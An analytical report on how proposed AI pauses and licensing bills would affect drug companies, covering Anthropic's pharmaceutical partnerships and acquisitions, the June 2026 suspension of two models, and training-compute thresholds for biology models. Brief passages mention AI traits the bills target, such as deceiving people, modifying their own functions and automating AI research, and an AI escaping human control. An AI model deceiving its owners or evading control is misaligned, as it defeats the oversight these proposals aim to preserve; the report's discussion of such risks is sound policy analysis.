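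Over several runs, Claude found all 11 of the problems needing action that the four human reviewers had found. In one timed run, it also flagged seven more that Enveda considered relevant and later resolved with the manufacturer. It misread a handwritten note but marked it for checking. The timed run took just under three hours, including the time people spent judging the flags, which was 89% less than the almost 26 hours the reviewers had needed.

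That figure comes from one comparison on one set of records, and records from another factory, with different forms or worse handwriting, could give a quite different result. The saving is also only about 23 hours of work on a drug that takes years to develop. Such savings could still add up, because paperwork had taken as much as 75% of the working time of Enveda's manufacturing chemists, according to 龙 in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！收购“一人药企”，联手6大巨头，最新研发进度曝光*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The seven missed problems may matter more than the hours, since a manufacturing fault can delay a trial.

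Claude also drafted two regulatory documents for Enveda. 龙 reports that one took four hours, compared with about three months for people doing similar work. The three months probably include a good deal of waiting and review, which a faster first draft doesn't remove. Enveda's reviewers had to correct a unit conversion error in a draft investigator's brochure, which summarizes for trial doctors what is known about a drug. Such errors can be dangerous in medicine, so the company still needs people who know the subject well enough to catch them.

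Three of the biotechs used Claude to design or improve molecules. Divergence Labs wants to treat food allergies by pulling an antibody called IgE off immune cells, whereas existing treatment only neutralises IgE circulating in the blood. Claude produced about 35,000 designs in a month with very little supervision. In early screening, 20 removed IgE from cells, three of them better than the standard drug. Generate Biomedicines used Claude to redesign part of the genetic instructions for a cancer treatment made from immune cells. One design was about 70% shorter than the standard version, and in laboratory tests cells using it made about ten times as many receptors that recognise a tumour.

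BigHat Biosciences tested about 1,010 variants of its molecules over ten weeks. Halfway through, Claude and the researchers went back to the raw data and changed the experiments and how they scored the results. The best variant bound its target more than ten times as strongly as before, and another molecule became far less likely to clump. But BigHat already had an automated laboratory and its own AI, and no second team worked on the same molecules without Claude, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from Claude.

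The other two partners want help with decisions. The Column Group is setting up a company, Pleiades, that will try to run many drug programmes with a small staff, and it has used Claude to assess 45 target-disease pairs. Bristol Myers Squibb uses Claude to analyse trial plans and estimate a trial's chance of success. Michael Pourdehnad, a senior vice-president at the company, said a single request produced a complete first analysis that would normally take people days.

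This last use could be the most valuable because it concerns trial failure, but it has the least evidence behind it. Pourdehnad described how quickly the analysis arrived, but it will take years of trial results to show whether the estimates are accurate. The two companies plan to look at success rates in early development when they expand the partnership in 2027.

### Losing two frontier models in June 2026

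The pharmaceutical industry experienced a limited AI pause in June 2026. On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for every customer that day to comply. Access began to return on 1 July, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

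No drug company or pharmaceutical trade association appears to have protested or reported any disruption. By the Sunday, however, more than 50 security leaders had signed a letter arguing that the order would make software flaws harder to find and fix, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Prompted to Take Down Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Drug companies may have complained in private, but the contrast suggests that the industry did not urgently need these two models.

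That doesn't show that the drug industry can do without general models. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only a few days before the US export control order, according to Neowin's *Anthropic pulls Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US export control order*, so hardly any drug company could have built important work around them. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards for biology, was available only to selected customers. Fable 5 was open to everyone, but Anthropic had blocked protein design and some other biological research in it because of the risk of biological weapons. All older Claude models remained available after the order.

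Anthropic introduced Claude Science, its main product for drug researchers, on 30 June, the day before access to the two models began to return. Scientists could evidently do useful work with the older models, which fits the idea that a halt to training would do drug companies little immediate harm.

Losing the older models as well would be more disruptive. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. It found that 47% of respondents' companies had replaced the model inside a working system in the past year. Of those, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, 36% needed more than a month, and only 13% found it almost effortless. The survey covered all industries, and drug companies might need longer because they would want to retest any system that handles records a regulator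 may inspect.

Companies had also chosen to make most of these replacements, and had a better model available. If a model were suddenly withdrawn, the work would stop until engineers connected a substitute, and if a law restricted general agents from every developer, there might be no comparable substitute. Enveda has limited this risk by giving Claude only read-only copies of the manufacturing files and keeping the official records in its own system. If Enveda lost access to Claude, its reviewers would have many more hours of reading to do, but they would still have all the records.

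The order also raised a problem especially for international companies. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note from a US law firm, advises companies to consider whether they need to check the nationality of people who use AI. If Anthropic had been able to separate its users by nationality, an American chemist at Bristol Myers Squibb could have kept the models while a foreign colleague lost them, and most of Novo Nordisk's staff in Denmark would have lost them too. A multinational drug company might accept a pause that applied equally to everyone but oppose one that relied on export controls.

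A second suspension would be a better test of the industry's dependence than the first. Since June, Anthropic has started a programme that lets trusted life-science organisations use its strongest models with looser safety limits, and has added Novo Nordisk as a partner. A company that redesigns its research around those models during 2027 would probably object if it lost them for three weeks.

### Can a law separate the two?

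Exempting predictive tools from an AI pause assumes that drug companies can use them without general agents. They technically can, because the two are separate software, but agents increasingly run the predictive tools. The protein-design experiment that Anthropic published in August shows how much of the work an agent can do.

Anthropic asked two Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, to design small proteins that would bind to 15 different target proteins. The models chose where on each target the new protein should attach, then ran several publicly available tools. Some tools proposed a shape, some found a chain of amino acids that would fold into it, and others predicted whether the result would bind. The models repeated this cycle and picked 30 designs for each target in each session, with no scientific help from people after the first instructions. Two outside companies, Adaptyv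 Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made and tested the proteins.

Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound to their targets. The success rate ranged from 22.6% to 35.1%, depending on the model and the set-up, compared with the 10% to 15% that Anthropic considers typical. Claude succeeded against 14 of the 15 targets, but all 90 designs failed against the other, a particularly smooth and flexible protein.

The comparison with typical projects is loose. When Claude worked on one target at a time, it could use up to 2,500 hours of computing on an advanced chip for each, and many of the targets were standard and already well studied. Anthropic also ran the study itself, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders, and beat human experts* points out, though outside companies did the laboratory tests. Small proteins of this type are not a standard form of medicine. A fairer test would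 give human experts the same tools and computing time.

Even so, the experiment gives some idea of what a drug company would lose under each kind of pause. If a law banned only the agent, a specialist would have to run the predictive tools, which usually takes days and often weeks. If a law stopped only the training of new models, the company would lose much less. Working on all the targets at once, Opus 4.8 had a success rate of 22.6%, only about four percentage points below Mythos Preview, and it succeeded on a protein involved in inflammation where Mythos Preview, the stronger model, had failed.

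Large drug companies employ specialists who can run predictive tools directly, but many small biotechs don't. Suppliers have begun to sell to these biotechs through general models. Agency AI Stack's *SandboxAQ* (2026) reports that SandboxAQ, which makes predictive models for drug discovery, now offers them inside Claude so that customers don't need to know how to program. If a law blocked access to the agent, these customers might be unable to use the predictive models even though they would still be legal.

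General models also help build predictive tools. Axiom, a company that predicts whether drugs will be toxic, writes much of its software with Claude, according to a testimonial in Anthropic's *Claude for Life Science Teams*. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (September 2026) describes how an unreleased general model rewrote the code of more than 30 open-source biology models in just under four weeks, making them about four times as fast on average. Anthropic has published the code, so drug companies would keep these gains in a pause but would have to wait longer for the next ones.

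Predictive tools can therefore be used without agents, though they then need more skilled labour and improve more slowly. A large company that values AI mainly for discovery could accept an exemption limited to those tools. Bristol Myers Squibb and Novo Nordisk, which are introducing general models across their whole business, would want a broader exemption.

The line between predictive tools and general agents will be hardest to draw in automated laboratories. Genentech, part of the Swiss drug company Roche, says it is using Claude to prepare for laboratories that run experiments in a continuous loop. In such a laboratory, an agent could retrain a predictive tool on the results of its own experiments. Exempting the predictive tool from a pause would protect only one step of the loop. A drug company with such a laboratory would do better to ask for an exemption based on the user or the purpose,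 so that an approved company could keep using agents for medical research. Anthropic already decides access to its strongest models in much the same way through its programme for trusted life-science organisations.

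## AI developers as suppliers and competitors of drug companies

The companies that rent general AI models to drug companies have begun to develop medicines themselves. When Anthropic launched Claude for Life Sciences in October 2025, it sold only software and said it wanted Claude to be "capable of supporting the entire process", from early discovery to commercialisation. A year later it owned two biotechs, ran its own biology laboratory and had tested in mice a treatment for a childhood muscle disease. A pause on frontier AI might therefore slow a drug company's new competitor as well as its supplier.

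### From selling software to developing medicines

Anthropic bought its first biotech, Coefficient Bio, in April 2026. It paid about $400 million in shares, according to press reports collected by The Decoder, though both companies declined to comment. Coefficient was eight months old, and Fierce Biotech's *Anthropic acquires stealth AI startup Coefficient Bio in $400M deal* puts its staff at six, which makes the price about $67 million per employee. Coefficient had built software for planning drug research, but Anthropic probably wanted the staff more. The Next Web's *Anthropic just paid $400 million for a startup* points to their expertise in designing proteins and modelling biological molecules.

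On 30 June, at the launch of Claude Science, Anthropic announced its own drug programmes. The Decoder reported that they would cover diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable and concentrate on the stages before human trials. Anthropic said that this suited its mission and that first-hand experience would help it build better models for the whole industry. It wanted to "get deeply involved in real drug programs" to find out what slows drug development (quoted in Udinmwen, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%*). Zubair Jandali, who runs Anthropic's sales to healthcare and life-science companies, also said at the launch that "Claude can run the work", according to MedCity News. A model that could run the work would also let a company with very few scientists compete with the drug companies Jandali was selling to.

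Anthropic then bought Mithril Medicine, a company that had worked in almost exactly that way. Mithril was developing treatments for two rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy, a group of inherited muscle-wasting diseases. Its only full-time employee, Cody Tranbarger, paid 11 outside laboratories to run the experiments and used Claude to handle contracts, shipping and scheduling. In less than 18 months he took one treatment from an idea to promising early results in mice. Even with Claude's help, human trials of that treatment could start at the end of 2028 at the earliest, according to 龙. Tranbarger now works at Anthropic and plans several new programmes.

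*AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers* (Ellis-Taitt, 2026) dates the Mithril purchase to July. Anthropic announced the purchase on 27 October, the day after it filed the prospectus for its share sale. The prospectus put the discovery of cures first among AI's benefits.

Anthropic's biology laboratory is in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company's head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, confirmed the lab's existence in September, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026). The same month, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover an enzyme system with similarities to the gene-editing tool CRISPR. *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio* (Mills, 2026) reports that some scientists thought the company had overstated the finding.

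OpenAI has stayed closer to selling software and doesn't appear to have any drug programmes of its own. In October it bought Orchestra Bio, which makes agents that track drug programmes, for an undisclosed price. If a factory spoils a batch of a drug, the agents work out which trial dates will slip and what the team can do about it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Buys One-Person Biotech to Prove Claude Can Make Drugs* (2026). OpenAI will add Orchestra's technology to its Rosalind models. Google has drug programmes through Isomorphic Labs, which planned to have its first drugs in human trials by the end of 2026.

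Ellis-Taitt reports that Edward Kliphuis of the venture capital firm Sofinnova expects an AI developer to buy an entire drug company in 2027. This is one investor's forecast, and biotech investors gain when new buyers appear. Anthropic could probably afford a small or medium-sized drug company. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), it had $131 billion on hand before its share sale. It has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, so it might prefer to pay in shares, as it reportedly did for Coefficient.

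### What each side has that the other lacks

A drug company would give an AI developer several things at once, although the developer could get some of them more cheaply.

| Asset | Who has it | How the other side could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | AI developers | Rent them |
| Computing power | Mostly AI developers | Rent it or build a data centre |
| Unpublished experimental and trial data | Mostly large drug companies | Run new experiments, buy biotechs or pay for access |
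| Trial operations | Large drug companies and contractors | Hire a contractor |
| Manufacturing | Large drug companies and contractors | Hire a contractor |
| Sales forces | Large drug companies | Recruit one, license the drug to a company that has one, or buy that company |

Large drug companies are spending more on computing, but far less than AI developers. Eli Lilly and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed in January to put $1 billion into a joint AI laboratory over five years. Anthropic's computing commitments are about 800 times that amount. Lilly's share can pay for very good predictive tools, but not for a general model to rival Claude.

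The ability to run trials gives drug companies limited protection from new competitors, because anyone with enough money can hire a company to run them. ICON, a Dublin company that runs trials for drug companies, had about 40,200 employees in 55 countries in June, according to *Anthropic's new pharma deal targets paperwork, not molecules* (Constantin, 2026). In July, ICON agreed to use Claude throughout its trials. Anthropic could pay ICON to test a medicine, just as a biotech would. Anthropic would still need its own doctors and regulatory specialists to decide which trials were worth running, but they are easier to recruit than 40,000 people.

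Data are harder to buy. *AI公司竞相布局生命科学，但药物研发的赢家可能仍是大型制药企业* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, argues that large drug companies may gain more from AI than the developers do. The drug companies own the unpublished results and can rent models from several developers at once. Anthropic can produce some data in its own laboratory, where an experiment may take days, but it cannot quickly reproduce years of results from patients.

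The argument is weaker for diseases in which a drug company has little experience. Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026), a republished Reuters report, quotes Matt Truppo, who heads AI strategy for research at Sanofi, as saying that a model "breaks down very quickly" without data to train on. He said Sanofi may need some time to extend its gains from AI beyond the diseases on which it has the most data. Anthropic starts at less of a disadvantage in a disease that few companies have studied, such as a rare muscular dystrophy.

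### Who may train on the data

Novo Nordisk and Sanofi told Reuters that they do not give AI developers their proprietary data to train models. Novo can still use Claude on confidential work, because Claude's parameters don't change when it reads a file to answer a scientist's request. Training a model on the file would change its parameters, and what the model learned could then benefit every customer, as well as Anthropic's own drug programmes.

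Bristol Myers Squibb also uses Claude to analyse proprietary data when planning trials. It has not published its contract terms, so outsiders can't tell whether it has set the same limit on training.

Anthropic and OpenAI need data from biotech and other industries to build superhuman AI for those fields, but many companies don't trust them with it, according to The Information's *Why Biotech and Banks Fear Handing Anthropic Their Data*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have been approaching biotechs for drug data, according to a summary of The Information's reporting in AIAIAI.FYI's *Health & biomed*. Anthropic also hopes to sell Claude Science to the same biotechs.

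A biotech short of money may be more willing than Sanofi to sell access to its data, though that data may be the main reason a larger drug company would want to acquire the biotech. It could instead use Lilly's TuneLab, which doesn't require it to hand over its data. Lilly is therefore competing with AI developers for biotechs' data, years before any of those developers could have a medicine on the market.

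Drug companies have less reason to support a pause because they can already keep their data out of training. One that fears Anthropic as a competitor can refuse to let Anthropic train on its data and still pay to use Claude, without needing a new law. Other companies can still sell Anthropic their data. A halt to training would make that data less useful to an AI developer, but only if the halt also covered specialised biology models. If lawmakers exempted those models to please drug companies, Anthropic could train one on data it had bought from biotechs.

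### The head of Novartis on Anthropic's board

Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, joined Anthropic's board in April 2026 (BioCentury, *Novartis’ Narasimhan joins Anthropic board*, 2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust appointed him. Its members have no financial stake in Anthropic, and their job is to keep the company to its public-benefit mission. Anthropic said the trust's appointees now made up a majority of the seven-member board, but R&D World pointed out that the company has not specified who all of them are.

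The seat gives Narasimhan less power than this majority suggests. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's founders will largely control the company through a special class of shares, and the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Narasimhan's acceptance suggests that he thinks well of Anthropic and expects AI to matter to medicine. Anthropic wanted someone who knew how to bring new technology to the public under strict regulation, and its president, Daniela Amodei, noted that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines. But his seat on the board is not evidence of what Novartis thinks about a pause, because the trust chose him and a director has to act in the interests of the company on whose board he sits. He was a director when Dario Amodei called for slower progress in September, but this doesn't show whether he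 agreed. He has publicly rejected hopes of an AI cure for cancer within five to ten years. Novartis also designs drugs with Isomorphic, which belongs to the same group as one of Anthropic's main rivals.

Narasimhan's seat on Anthropic's board may matter more at PhRMA. He used to chair the association and was still on its board when he joined Anthropic's. If PhRMA discussed an AI pause, he could explain Anthropic's case for slowing down to the heads of other drug companies, or he might have to recuse himself because of a conflict of interest. He would be only one of many directors, but PhRMA would still find it awkward to support a measure to hold Anthropic back.

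Narasimhan might have to give up his post at either Novartis or Anthropic if the two companies became competitors. The Clayton Act, a US antitrust law, generally bars one person from being a director or officer of two competing companies, with exceptions where the competing sales are small. Anthropic sells no medicines, so the rule probably doesn't affect him today, but it could if Anthropic bought a drug company whose products competed with those of Novartis.

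### Slowing a competitor or weakening a supplier

Drug companies disagree about whether AI developers are competitors, partners or suppliers. GSK's chief scientific officer, Tony Wood, sees Anthropic "as another competitor", while two Anthropic customers, Bristol Myers Squibb and Novo, see AI companies more as partners. Aliza Apple, who runs TuneLab at Lilly, said that Lilly at first regarded AI companies as vendors and increasingly regards them as collaborators, but she would not guess what they would be in a year.

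AI developers are still a distant threat to drug companies as makers of medicines. Suppose Anthropic's muscular dystrophy treatment enters trials at the end of 2028 and the trials take 95 months, CBO's average. With regulatory review, it would reach the market around the middle of 2037. At the cost of capital in Adams's model, a dollar of sales that a competitor lost to it then would be worth about 40 cents today. By Chancellor's figures, a drug entering trials has a 6.7% chance of approval, which reduces the expected loss to less than 3 cents. Losing a dollar's worth of help from Claude next year, by contrast, would cost a drug company nearly a dollar in today's terms.

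The calculation covers only one medicine, but Anthropic could start developing dozens or buy one already in late trials. It could also lose interest, since drug development takes a decade and its shareholders will judge it every quarter. But for now, a drug company would gain little from delaying Anthropic's medicines and could lose a good deal if it lost access to Anthropic's models.

AI developers already compete with drug companies for scientists, biotechs and data, and a halt to training wouldn't prevent this. Anthropic could still pay $400 million for a small team, and Tranbarger could continue his work with the current Claude. A ban on agents would slow him much more, but every drug company that rents agents would lose them too.

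A halt to training would help large drug companies by slowing a competitor and hurt them by slowing a supplier, but both effects would be moderate. Lilly has its own predictive models and might find it easier to attract biotechs to TuneLab if Anthropic's models stopped improving. For Lilly or GSK, the benefit could outweigh the harm, as long as existing models stayed in use. Bristol Myers Squibb and Novo have tied more of their plans to Claude, so the harm to their supplier would probably matter more to them. All four could afford to hire people to do some of an agent's work.

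**Biotechs that rent everything** would lose most from limits on agents. Tranbarger was an extreme example before he joined Anthropic. Without an agent, he would have had to manage 11 laboratories himself or hire staff, and a company of two or three people costs far more than a company of one. Investors in such biotechs would also lose if a pause made AI developers less eager to buy them. The venture firm Dimension held about half of Coefficient and earned a reported return of 38,513%. At a price of $400 million, that implies an investment of about half a million dollars.

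**AI-first drug firms** have the strongest reason to want general agents held back, because an agent that designs molecules with free tools competes directly with what they sell. Ellis-Taitt thinks they have only a short time to show that AI developers can't build or buy the same thing. A pause that exempted their predictive tools would give them more time, but it would not help firms such as Axiom, which build their products with rented models. Few of the firms that would gain most from such a pause are likely to spend enough on research to join PhRMA, the industry's most powerful lobby, so they would have little say in it.

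The form of the pause could reverse some of these interests. If a law stopped AI developers from releasing new models but let them use those models internally, Anthropic could design medicines with models that its customers could not use. A drug company would then have a weaker supplier and a stronger competitor, and even GSK would have reason to object. An exemption for medical research would restore the drug company's access to agents, but it would also cover Anthropic's own drug programmes unless lawmakers excluded AI developers.

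## Which drug-discovery systems the current pause proposals would stop

The strictest current proposal for an AI pause would let regulators exempt "medical technology". It is a draft international agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like today's methods. It appears to be the only current proposal with a medical exemption. Most of the American proposals would still leave drug companies' predictive tools alone, because they target much larger models. The general agents that drug companies rent are much more likely to be restricted.

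### The Sanders-Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause work on advanced AI, defined as systems that take 10^25 or more operations to train. *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) takes this threshold from the sponsors' section-by-section summary. The pause would start at once and end when the new Department of AI was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Few government departments are fully staffed, so a drug company could not plan around an end date. After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department, including a drug company that trained a large enough model of its own.

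The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), a one-page summary, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes a higher bar, under which the AI must exceed human ability. If matching people is enough, Claude and ChatGPT might already qualify. AlphaFold would not, because although it far exceeds people at predicting protein shapes, it can do little else. The summary mentions no exemption for medicine or for narrow AI.

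A third provision could affect drug companies more than either of these. It would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The traits include the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up, and the ability to hack into computers. Roll Call also lists deceiving people, modifying the system's own functions, and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

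The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Taken literally, the bill could therefore make it illegal for Bristol Myers Squibb to keep using Claude. The company would be in the same position as Anthropic's customers in June, except that it would also lose OpenAI's and Google's best models.

Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, reads the text about as broadly as possible. The new department might decide that a customer who rents a model does not possess or deploy it. But a drug company's lawyers would probably not want to wait for a test case, because people who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

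In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" to ban recursive self-improvement, or AI that designs and builds better AI. A bill that regulated only AI developers' own research would suit drug companies much better. But when an interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar referred to the September bill, which mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it.

### MIRI's draft agreement

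*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition of countries, led by the United States and China, that would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations. Runs of 10^22 to 10^24 operations would need approval, and smaller runs would not. Companies could keep using existing models and adapt them to their own data with up to 10^23 operations of further training.

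Drug companies might find the approval process harder to accept than the thresholds. A company would have to submit all its training code and give the agreement's technical staff access to all its training data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the data centre and approve the run in writing. To protect trade secrets, the draft requires that the staff be supervised and what they look at be logged, and it forbids inspectors to take away storage devices. But Sanofi and Novo Nordisk won't let AI developers train on their proprietary data, so they would be unlikely to want to show it to officials from two governments.

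Runs that need approval would also have to use only methods on an official list. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 (2024) places atoms with a method that engineers had developed for generating images. A company that wanted to try a similarly new method would first have to persuade the technical staff to add it to the list.

The medical exemption could remove some of these obstacles. The head of the technical body could let a medical project exceed 10^24 operations under supervision, or presume approval for a smaller one. But exemptions would be discretionary, and a drug company would have no right to one. The United States and China could each veto any exemption, so either could block one that mainly helped the other's drug industry.

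The draft would also require any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. The $1 billion laboratory that Eli Lilly is building with Nvidia would far exceed that threshold. Smaller clusters are exempt only if they aren't networked into a larger one. Lilly's TuneLab trains a shared model across several companies' computers, so inspectors might treat those computers as one cluster.

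### Biology models against the thresholds

The largest published biology models fall between the two proposals' limits. Evo 2, an Arc Institute model that analyzes and generates DNA sequences, has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each letter, so Evo 2 needed about 2.2 × 10^24 operations. ESM3, which designs proteins, needed about 1.1 × 10^24. AlphaFold 3 trained on 256 chips for around 20 days, or about 4 × 10^22 operations.

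Most drug companies' own tools are much smaller. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations. At that rate, a heart-toxicity model that trains for one day on one chip uses about 9 × 10^19 operations, less than a hundredth of the amount that would require approval.

Developers rarely publish figures for their best general models. Outsiders estimate about 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, and the frontier models of late 2026 have probably used more. The table shows how each proposal would affect a new model of the same size.

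| Model | Training operations | Sanders-Casar pause | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-toxicity model (example) | 9 × 10^19 | Allowed | Allowed |
| AlphaFold 3 | 4 × 10^22 | Allowed | Needs approval |
| ESM3 | 1.1 × 10^24 | Allowed | Banned without an exemption |
| Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10^24 | Allowed | Banned without an exemption |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | Paused | Banned |

ESM3 exceeds the MIRI limit by only about a tenth, so its developers could have complied by training it for slightly less time. The Sanders-Casar threshold is higher, but a successor to Evo 2 that used five times as much computing power would cross it.

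Isomorphic Labs or a large drug company could easily afford to train a model using 10^25 operations. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, that would take about 2.7 million hours of H100 time. At $2 an hour, it would cost about $5.4 million, and perhaps two or three times that in practice, because real training runs are usually less efficient. If either company trained such a model, the pause would apply even if the model were trained only on biological data.

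### A halt to new data centres

Sanders also introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in March. It would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres in the United States until Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs, electricity bills and several other matters. One of those laws would have to bar the release of AI products until the federal government approved them as "safe and effective", the standard drug companies already have to meet. The bill has no exemption for medicine or research.

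It covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", without defining the phrase. It also covers any site above 20 megawatts with liquid cooling or very high-power racks. If a drug company wanted to install 1,000 advanced chips, they might draw 1.5 megawatts with cooling, far below the power limit. But they could well count as "at scale", and then the company could neither install them nor later replace them with better ones. Its existing computers and the data centres that run Claude could keep running, but AI developers could no longer build new data centres in the United States to meet growing demand.

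European companies could be worse off. The bill would ban exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws, and probably no country has such laws. Novo Nordisk in Denmark and Roche in Switzerland could then struggle to buy American chips for their own data centres until their governments passed comparable laws, including ones for sharing AI's profits with the public.

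### Slower releases and licences

Amodei's pacing plan would leave current models in use. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) lists its main parts as mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside AI companies, and government power to block training or releases. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Drug companies could presumably rent the new model during the wait, because the limit applies to AI development. If every wait delayed the next model by the full 90 days, customers would be getting new models about a year late after four generations.

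Predictive tools would not need an exemption from the waiting period, because they don't build general models. Risk assessments could still change what drug companies can use models for. Amodei writes that whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. A developer that had to satisfy outside auditors might block more biology work, as Anthropic blocked protein design in Fable 5.

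The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three and mentions no medical exemption in any of them. All three are about frontier models, so a drug company's own predictive tools are probably too small to be covered.

Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require AI developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Drug companies would have to wait for that approval, while Anthropic might already be using the model in its own drug programmes. The SAFE AI Act would reduce this advantage by having government evaluators test models before developers use them internally, as well as before release.

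The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three that directly limits the pace of AI progress. The government's AI testing centre could make companies limit how fast their models' abilities grow or the resources they use to develop them. Most of this would start after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

The same bill would make AI developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Suppose an agent in an automated laboratory ordered the wrong chemical and a delivery driver was hurt. If the developer had to pay, it might raise its prices or forbid customers to connect its agents to laboratory equipment. Drug companies could therefore lose some uses of agents even without a pause.

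None of the three bills overrides stronger state laws, so a drug company with a federal exemption might have to ask for another in California.

### Four ways to write an exemption

Lawmakers who wanted to protect drug discovery could exempt AI systems based on their training compute, scientific field, whether they act on their own, or who uses them.

A compute threshold is the easiest limit to apply, because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities in advance, so they use compute as a substitute. They cite research showing that, as methods improve, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about two thirds each year. To keep allowing the same abilities, regulators would have to lower a limit of 10^24 operations to about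 3.7 × 10^22 after three years, and AlphaFold 3 would then be over it. The MIRI draft would also restrict AI research to try to prevent such improvements, but its officials could still lower the threshold at short notice, so a drug company that planned a large model around today's threshold would be taking a risk.

An exemption for biology or medicine would solve that problem but create a bigger loophole. OpenAI sells GPT-Rosalind for drug discovery, so it could describe a much larger successor as a medical model. Regulators could require an exempt model to learn only biology, but biologists write code, so a developer could reasonably argue that a good biology model needs practice at programming. With enough of that practice, the model might also be good at AI research, which the pause is meant to stop.

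Inspectors can enforce a simple cap on computing power without looking inside a training run, by counting chips and measuring electricity use. To check that a model is really for biology, they have to examine the data and exercises in every large run, and again whenever the developer changes them. A narrow rule would at least give AI developers less reason to cheat than a law that closed their whole business.

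The third approach would exempt systems that answer questions but don't act. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and colleagues proposed such a system in 2025, called Scientist AI. One part would develop theories to explain observations, and another would use them to answer questions, giving probabilities instead of a single confident answer. The system would have no goals of its own. A drug company could ask it how likely patients would be to benefit from a pill that blocks a certain enzyme, and scientists would decide what to do with the answer. It would have far broader knowledge than a predictive tool, but would lack the independence that worries Bengio in AI agents.

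A programmer can turn a system that answers questions into one that acts by writing a short program that repeatedly asks the model what to do next, carries out the answer and reports the result. Regulators would therefore have to examine both the model and what each customer had connected to it. They would also have to decide how to treat older software such as AstraZeneca's REINVENT, which learns to design molecules by trial and error. The part of REINVENT that proposes molecules is called an "agent", although it only writes chemical structures. A badly worded law could ban REINVENT while allowing a far more capable model that a programmer could turn into an agent.

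An exemption for vetted users would avoid these questions about the software. Anthropic's programme for trusted life-science organisations already works this way, and access to AlphaFold 3 partly does. Google DeepMind gives researchers the model's parameters only on request and for non-commercial work. This excludes most of the work drug companies do, for business as well as safety reasons. Governments have experience with vetting too, since American laboratories must register before they can keep certain dangerous germs and toxins.

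But if a law stopped the training of new general models, even a vetted drug company would have no new one to rent, unless lawmakers also let an AI developer train one for it. Vetting is better suited to limits on agents, though a biotech with three employees may lack the security and compliance departments that large drug companies have to fill in the forms. Checking a company's identity and safeguards also can't guarantee how every employee will use the model.

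### Medicines and weapons

A biology model that doesn't concern people who fear losing control of AI can still worry people who fear weapons. A model that only predicts a molecule's toxicity cannot copy itself to another computer, deceive its owners or plan anything. But in 2022, scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug company, reported that software they normally used to avoid toxic molecules could also be made to propose them.

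An exemption that suits the first group may therefore alarm the second. Low compute, a specialised field and no ability to act all make a system less likely to escape human control, but they are a poor guide to whether it could help someone make a weapon.

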